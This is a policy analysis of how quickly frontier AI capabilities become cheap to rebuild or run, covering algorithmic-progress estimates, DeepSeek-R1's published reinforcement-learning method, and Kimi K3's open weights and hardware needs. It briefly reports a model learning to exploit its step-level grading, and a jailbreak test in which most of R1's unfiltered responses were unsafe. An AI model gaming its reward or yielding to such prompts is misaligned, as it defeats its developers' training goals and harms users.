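*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the compute a language model needs. It fits a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of more compute from that of later methods. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

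If the compute needed for a capability falls by a constant factor of three each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take C₀/3ᵗ after *t* years. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, and someone trying to rebuild it has 1,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The chips alone would cost about $25 million at the price Solaiman and colleagues found in 2025.

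| Years after the original | Compute needed | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 12 days |

A moderately well-funded company could therefore match the original after three years, if the rate held and the company had everything else it needed. The result depends heavily on the rate. At Gundlach's 1.6-fold a year for small models, the same company would still need about nine months of training after five years.

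More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's figure in December 2025 was about sixfold a year, with very wide uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a severalfold yearly fall, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name. That matters for rebuilding because developers publish far more about their algorithms than their data.

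The highest estimate comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently at each date. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, this one includes gains from post-training.

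This is closer to what a rebuilder cares about, which is the cost of catching up with an existing model. But changes in how developers prepare models for tests can distort the result. Newer models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions or been trained for that kind of question, so they may match an older model's score without matching its general ability. Distillation from stronger models can also make newer ones look cheaper. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the result was an overestimate for several reasons.

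The upper figure, 60-fold a year, may describe 2023 to 2025 well, but it is hard to believe that it could continue for long. After three years at that rate, the computing needed to train a model near today's frontier would fall from 10^26 FLOP to about 5 × 10^20. That is roughly half of what GPT-2 took, which was about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming 100 billion tokens of training.

### Gains that depend on scale

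All these rates assume that algorithmic progress reduces the computing everyone needs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study that attributes much of the measured progress to the growth of training runs. They first removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiplied together came to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap.

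This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they compared architectures at different sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. Since then almost all have been transformers, which process many words at once. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the task, from about 8 times less computing than the LSTM for an easy target to 29 times less for a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the reduction is 352-fold.

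A second change also helps more at large scale. In 2022 developers learned that they had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this contributes another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the reconstructed total is 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues considered such effects but left them out of their main model because their data suggested the effects were negligible.

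*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the difference in two formulas. If *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute, the usual assumption is

C = A × T,

so that better algorithms help everyone in proportion. An extreme version of scale dependence is

C = min(A, T) × T.

If a developer has T = 10 and *A* rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 1,000 under the first formula. It stays at 100 under the second, because the developer lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms. Real algorithms probably fall between the two.

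Algorithmic progress may offer little help to someone trying to rebuild a frontier model with very few resources. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the decade, less than chips did. Past gains are also hard to extrapolate, because the largest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which everyone has already done. Progress measured against a 2012 method can look exponential even if a developer who already uses current methods gains nothing from it.

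The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth of GPT-2, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. A small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement changes them noticeably. Nobody has spent much effort on making LSTMs work well at large scale. The study also leaves out post-training and anything after 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but offers another possible explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. If so, a cap on training runs might redirect researchers towards methods that suit small runs. The speedrun offers some inconclusive support for this. Competitors made a very small model 35 times faster to train in two years, but the gains were only slightly larger for the smallest model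 than for bigger ones, and none of the innovations clearly depends on scale.

In its three-and-a-half-month run, the company with 1,000 H100s would use almost 300 times the study's 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would get the full benefit of the transformer. Scale dependence is therefore a strong reason to expect that hobbyists won't rebuild frontier models, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of companies or governments with a few thousand chips. Those companies and governments would miss out only on newer methods that need even larger clusters, and there is little public evidence on how important those methods are.

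### Why a current model would be harder

Two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019, when it was among the best language models. They did not have to wait years for prices to fall, because GPT-2 was cheap to train from the start. Grok 4 took more than 500,000 times as much training compute, which is more than any research programme gives away to master's students.

For a while, each generation of language models differed from the last mainly in how much computing it used. Willison (2024) quotes Karpathy saying that GPT-3 "didn't change too much at all about the model", although it trained on far more text. Anyone who understood the GPT-2 paper already knew most of what they needed to build GPT-3, and mainly lacked the chips and the text.

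Current models also depend on methods and data that GPT-2 did not use. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text. Developers now put a great deal of work into post-training, but they publish little about how they do it, with the partial exception of DeepSeek-R1. Post-training has no public dataset comparable to the Protein Data Bank, so a rebuilder would have to produce its own human feedback and practice tasks, or distil them from someone else's model.

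People who rebuild an old model can use newer ones as tools. Karpathy trained his $73 version of GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, whose pages Hugging Face selected with a filter trained on ratings by Llama 3, a far more capable model than GPT-2. A developer trying to match the frontier has only weaker models to work with.

The price history matters more for an agreement that is meant to last. If a capability is dangerous in itself, it stays dangerous as it ages, and the number of groups able to rebuild it grows each year. A treaty that caps training compute at a fixed level would gradually allow capabilities it originally ruled out. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years to keep that capability out of reach.

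## DeepSeek-R1: a training method becomes public

Leading developers publish little about post-training. One example is OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which helped a great deal on hard problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. It also reported that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the practice problems or the rewards. It showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning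 and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the rest.

About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that worked. Its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described how to train a reasoning model in several stages, and the company released the resulting model, R1, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* that September, reported the results in more detail, with a long supplement. OpenAI has since withdrawn two of the three original o1 models from its programming interface and marked the third for retirement, but nobody can withdraw R1 in this way.

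### How the method works

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that it had trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek first made an experimental version called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. Pick problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek collected about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to mark automatically.
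2. Have the model attempt each problem 16 times, writing down its reasoning and then its answer. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Score every attempt. A correct mathematical answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and there is a separate reward for laying out the response properly. Nobody marks the reasoning itself.
4. Compare each attempt's score with the others for the same problem. Then adjust the weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

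The comparison in the fourth step gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If a group has *G* attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model makes four attempts and two are correct. Leaving the layout reward aside, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each wrong attempt about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a larger effect on the model than a common one.

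If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems some of the time. At the start of training, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems.

GRPO also limits how far a single update can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs less computing than the usual algorithm, which trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

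DeepSeek researchers had already published the algorithm in early 2024, in a paper on a mathematics model, months before OpenAI announced o1. Guo and colleagues added evidence that it was enough to turn a large base model into a strong reasoner without any human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches when one failed.

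Some of that behaviour may have come from the base model, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the model's pre-training text contained a lot of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was weak at ordinary writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before a round of reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then fine-tuned on all of them and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but on a test of following precise instructions it scored 83.3%, compared with R1-Zero's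 46.6%.

### Results and costs

OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2% on the same AIME problems, so the two models were about level. That exam predates R1, however, so the training data could have included discussions of its problems. DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 exam, which took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of those problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 was close to the best published model in competition mathematics, though probably slightly behind.

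The training ran on 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, this was the first estimate DeepSeek had released of R1's cost.

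The $294,000 figure is easy to misread because it excludes the cost of training the base model, V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. On chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that would take about 2.3 million chip-hours, 15 times as many as the entire R1 budget. At the same rental rate, training V3 would have cost nearly $5 million. The $294,000 also excludes salaries, abandoned experiments and trial runs on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

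Someone repeating the work can avoid most of these extra costs, though, because DeepSeek also released V3. With that model and the published method, the remaining computing would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Before January 2025, they would have had to work out the method first.

### What DeepSeek kept back, and what others rebuilt

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, code for running them, and samples of the training data. It did not release the full set of practice problems, the 800,000 fine-tuning examples, the base model's pre-training text or the training code. The supplement gives the main training settings and outlines the training software, including how it moves models in and out of the chips' memory between stages. Another team would still have to write that software or adapt someone else's.

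Unusually, DeepSeek also described two failed approaches. It had tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but the steps were hard to define and grade, and the model learned to exploit the grading. It had also tried the kind of search that worked for the Go program AlphaGo, but there are far more ways to continue a text than a game of Go. DeepSeek did not claim that either approach was hopeless, but its account could save other teams time and computing power.

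Many teams tried to reproduce the work. A May 2025 survey of these attempts, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that replication studies had reached comparable performance with similar training procedures and entirely open data. The missing data was evidently a minor obstacle. Mathematics and programming contests have published thousands of problems with known answers, and DeepSeek had taken more than 7,000 programming problems from two contest sites.

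The survey's "comparable performance" refers to replications of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both start from a model that someone has already pre-trained. The replications therefore show that other teams could repeat the cheap part of the work, but not that they could have trained a base model as good as V3.

The size of the base model also matters a great deal. DeepSeek applied its methods to several smaller models from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and the results suggest what a team with less computing power could expect:

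| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | fine-tuning on R1's data | 72.6% |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | reinforcement learning | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | fine-tuning on R1's data | 28.9% |

After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored about 31 percentage points lower than R1-Zero. It did much better when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1, a form of distillation. A small team therefore gained more from R1's weights, which it could use to generate such examples, than from the training recipe. But distillation only helps a follower catch up, and Guo and colleagues conclude that going further may still require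 stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's earliest experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, had failed. The models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table did improve, perhaps because Qwen had built it for mathematics.

DeepSeek's own service checks conversations with a separate filter, which people who download R1 don't get. In a test with prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek advises others who offer the model to add a similar safeguard.

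### How much computing a new idea takes

R1 spread quickly because DeepSeek had already found that the method worked. An agreement to halt frontier development would also have to consider methods that nobody has found yet. If discovering them takes huge computing clusters, chip controls would slow that research as well as the training of large models.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested this on past discoveries. Barnett went through the technical reports on five open-weight models, the latest being Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and listed 36 pre-training innovations their developers had used. For each one, Barnett looked up the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips. The data are incomplete, and the hardware is known for only 23 of the 36.

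About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s, and about half needed no more total operations than training GPT-2. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on one machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that only very tight limits on computing would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that governments would also need other measures, such as laws on research.

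The half that needed little compute is mostly old, however. Eight of the 36 innovations date from 2024, and all eight took more compute than training GPT-2. Seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An experiment with 10^23 FLOP, typical of that group, would occupy eight H100s for about a year. Barnett finds that, excluding innovations that needed hardly any compute, the operations used for a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. That is far less than a frontier training run uses, but much easier to notice than eight chips in an office.

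The missing hardware data probably make the requirements look smaller than they were. Ten of the 13 innovations without a hardware figure took more than 10^22 FLOP, and few people would run experiments of that size on eight chips. If all ten needed more than eight H100s, 14 to 17 of the 36 innovations (39% to 47%) fit within that limit, so the main finding still holds.

A limit on hardware would rule out some innovations that a limit on total operations would allow, because some techniques take very few operations to test but need many chips at once. For example, one method of splitting a model across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Most of the 14 innovations known to fit on eight H100s also took fewer operations than GPT-2's training, so a government that already limited hardware to eight H100s would rule out only a few more by also limiting operations.

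Other gaps in the data could make Barnett's estimates too low or too high. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and Barnett did not count the earlier research that each innovation built on. The study also excludes post-training and anything that closed developers did not publish. But most of these researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly, so a team under a strict limit might have made the same discovery with less computing power.

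A further objection is that testing an idea takes more computing than having one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts Barnett's figures and adds that a cluster of eight H100s is small enough to be practically undetectable. But Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale. Some important innovations also help more as training runs grow, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. Researchers who want to know which ideas will improve a frontier model therefore need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. Scher points out that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing limits frontier research.

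Reinforcement learning looked useless on DeepSeek's first small models but worked on larger ones, so a team restricted to small models might well have given up on it. Eight chips would have needed about two years to supply the full 147,000 chip-hours used for R1. Small clusters can produce new ideas, but a team with only a small cluster will reject some good ideas and keep some bad ones.

### Secrecy and rediscovery

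In 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 but withheld the full model, whereas in 2024 it sold access to o1 and withheld the method. Barnett could study only Llama and DeepSeek models in this way because their developers had described the training in detail, and the study doesn't cover what Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic may have discovered and kept private. DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine R1 before publication in *Nature*, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called "a rarity for an AI company".

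Companies have supplied most of the public knowledge about building large models. Of the 36 innovations Barnett examined, 29 came from industry and seven from universities. DeepSeek produced five of the eight from 2024. Industry's share across the whole field is probably lower, since Barnett started from the models of two companies and developers tend to cite their own work. Even so, a few companies now seem to decide how much outsiders learn. If Meta and DeepSeek stopped publishing, academic work would continue, but outsiders would have much less evidence about what works at full scale.

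R1 also shows how little a company may gain by keeping a method secret. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, but about four months later DeepSeek published one that did roughly as well. OpenAI had helped by announcing that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and that more of it worked better, which is valuable to a team deciding how to use its chips. OpenAI researchers reportedly also suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

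DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math, which cannot have learned from o1's reasoning because Qwen released it in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-following version. This is good evidence that the method works without a reasoning model to copy. It doesn't settle how much R1 relied on OpenAI's work, because R1 started from a different base model.

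One rediscovery doesn't prove that secrets in general last only a few months. Outsiders hear about a secret method when someone rediscovers and publishes it, but they can't count the methods that remain secret. R1's method may have been unusually easy to rediscover, because the algorithm was already public and mathematics problems take little work to mark.

When someone rediscovers a secret method, one publication is enough to make it public, as happened with GPT-2 in 2019. Huan Sun, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. An agreement among the leading American companies to keep their methods private would not have prevented DeepSeek from publishing, because DeepSeek was not one of them.

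The published method needs a quick and reliable way to check each answer, which exists for a mathematics problem but not for an essay. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks on a common test of software repairs, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary V3. Guo and colleagues expected to improve on this in later versions, but a team trying to rebuild one of those versions from the R1 paper alone would have had to work out the improvements itself.

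## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model anyone may download

DeepSeek's paper gave other teams a training method, but they still had to do the training. Anyone who downloads a finished model can skip the training too. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which scored close to the best models American companies were selling.

### The release

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). At first people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and programming interface. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised the weights by 27 July. The company published them that day with a 47-page technical report, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. It also released some of the software it uses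 to run the model efficiently. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that the company kept back the full training data and parts of the training process.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Like V3, it is a "mixture of experts". Most of its parameters belong to 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion parameters in use at any one time. This design saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to be loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

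The licence on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page gives anyone free permission to use, copy, change, fine-tune and sell K3, with two main conditions. A company that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company, laboratory or government that runs K3 purely for its own purposes, and the licence has no clause for withdrawing the permission later.

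### How close to the frontier

Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models on sale. K3's documentation compares the three on dozens of tests. Moonshot ran many of them itself and took some scores from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two companies that test other developers' models.

| Test | Who measured it | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
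|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Artificial Analysis | 58.7 | 60.2 | 56.1 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, as a rating) | Artificial Analysis | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 |
| Finance Agent | Vals AI | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | Moonshot | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |

On the four outside measurements, K3 is a little behind Fable 5 and about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 wins on SWE-Marathon, but Moonshot notes that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of those tasks. This apparently means that a weaker model took over, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

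K3 scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and ranked fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It was also the first open model to top the WebDev Arena, which ranks models by how well they build websites.

K3's abilities are more uneven than these scores suggest. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 is far behind the frontier in mathematics and, in an independent British test, in cybersecurity. It suggests that distillation could explain both gaps. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and Moonshot had not publicly responded when the weights came out. If the first accusation is true, K3 is this good partly because Anthropic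 was selling access to a better model. In that case, a halt that kept new closed models off the market would also slow open-weight developers, because they would have no new closed models to distill.

### Who can run it

Running a model at a useful speed normally requires fitting all its weights into the chips' memory. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights of 4 bits, or half a byte, each, so they take up 1.4 terabytes. That would require 18 standard H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 10 H200s, which have 141. LLaMA lost some quality when people compressed it to 4 bits, but Moonshot trained K3 to work at this precision, so the 4-bit version is the original.

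The files are somewhat larger than this, at 1.56 terabytes, partly because the format, MXFP4, stores a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights. Just holding the files in memory takes 20 H100s or 12 H200s. An operator usually needs more, because K3 also requires working memory for the text it is processing, and data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight.

A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running K3 on two servers with 16 H200 chips in total. The weights took up 103 gigabytes on each chip, and working memory took up about 8. The working memory could hold roughly 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the million that K3 can handle at once. The model took 13 minutes to start. It wrote 17 tokens a second for a single user and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests.

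Newer chips have more memory and can process the 4-bit format directly. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Either set makes up a single server, although the developers warn that K3 "can barely fit" on the B300s. An operator using B200s, Nvidia's previous generation, needs at least 16.

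After LLaMA leaked, hobbyists had to work out for themselves how to run it. Before releasing K3, Moonshot worked with the developers of vLLM and other programs for running models, so vLLM could publish instructions on the same day as the weights. Hyperstack, a cloud company, had K3 running a day later.

Prices from earlier cases give a rough idea of the cost of running K3. Three servers with eight H100s each have 1.92 terabytes of memory, enough in principle to hold K3 and leave some working memory. At the 2025 price of about $25,000 each, the 24 chips would cost about $600,000. Renting the three servers at the hourly rate Karpathy paid, $24 each, would cost $72 an hour, or about $52,000 a month. Newer chips cost more each, but an operator needs fewer of them. These sums are small for a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group, and trivial for a government.

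Running a private copy is still a poor way to save money. Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of output. The user with 16 H200s produced about 530,000 tokens an hour at the highest load tested. Even at the H100 rental rate, which is probably too low for H200s, that output would cost about $90 per million tokens. A busy operator could get a much lower cost per token, since output was still rising with the number of requests. But people with light workloads have little reason to run K3 themselves unless they want to keep their data private, alter the model, or make sure nobody can cut off their access. A state worried about an agreement might want all three. If it had 100,000 H100s, it could run about 4,000 copies at 24 chips each.

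Most individuals can only run much smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on a good gaming card. It scores 20 on a later version of Artificial Analysis's index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On the same version, K3's successor K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with older frontier models within a year or less. Someone with a gaming computer therefore gets a capability later than someone with a server.

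### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag of an open-weight model, researchers look for the date when closed models first reached the same level. The published results range from three to ten months:

| What the researchers compared | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Same index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Same index, stricter rule for catching up | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
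| One model, GLM-5.2, on Artificial Analysis's index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind if the scores are taken at face value.

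But the scores are uncertain, and a difference of two points could be due to chance. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this lenient test, the average lag for early 2026 is four months. It rises to six if the open model must have the higher score outright.

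Epoch AI repeats the comparison for every day in the period and averages the results. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so the average includes the wait between releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) instead measures each model once, on its release date, when its lag is smallest. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 became the first closed model to reach that level. The best closed model had already reached 60 by then.

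The choice of tests affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and sets a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. It measures lag as the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The current lag is four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

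The likely explanation is that developers of open models leave test questions in their training data or tune their models to do well on known tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests, and says its estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. If so, the lag on real work could be longer, because ordinary work resembles a private test more than a public one. But other errors can exaggerate the lag. Researchers often test open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores of closed models.

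According to Epoch AI's summary, the six-to-seven-month gap in the last row is for cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. Tom's Hardware describes it more broadly, as a gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The result doesn't show that the general lag grew from four months in May to six or seven in October.

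Tom's Hardware also reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of three to six months in September 2026, but doesn't explain how Mozilla reached that figure. Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report gives the gap as 3% of performance. Converting that percentage into months would require knowing how quickly the closed models were improving. On a test where every model scores above 90%, a 3% gap could take a long time to close.

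The general estimates in the table don't include K3, but index scores give a range for its lag. K3 scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index. Closed models first reached 51 in March 2026, with GPT-5.4, and Fable 5 was at 60 by 17 June, so closed models must have passed K3's score between those dates. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, which puts it between six weeks and five months behind on this measure. It was further behind in mathematics and cybersecurity. All these figures compare open models only with closed models that outsiders can test, and closed developers sometimes have stronger models that they haven't released.

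The lag can change over time. Epoch AI's average of three months for 2023 to 2025 is close to its later figure of four months. *How far behind are open models* finds the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Tom's Hardware forecasts a lag of up to nine months if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to models they can distil.

A lag in months also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a given purpose. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. R1 was about as far behind the frontier as K3 is, so the difference is in what the models can do. One commenter on *How far behind are open models* sometimes chooses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model over Claude Opus 4.6 because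 the weaker model forces them to keep checking the code.

### Old weights can improve

People can learn to get more out of a model after its weights are released. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, while the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, scores 142.2. This nine-point gain is larger than the average gap of eight points between the best open and closed models in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about a fifth more computing in total than V3. Anyone who downloaded V3 in December 2024 already had most of what went into a much stronger model, although no test of V3 at the time could have shown it. Other developers can also improve a released model, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's Qwen2-Math.

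People can sometimes improve K3's results without training it, by giving it tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, K3 answers 43.5% of the questions correctly without tools and 56.0% with tools such as web search. On ZeroBench, a test of reasoning about images, running Python programs raises its score from 23% to 41%. The software that manages the model's work on a task can matter much less. Moonshot reports a score of 67.5% on the programming test DeepSWE with its own software, and the official leaderboard lists 67.3% with a simpler program.

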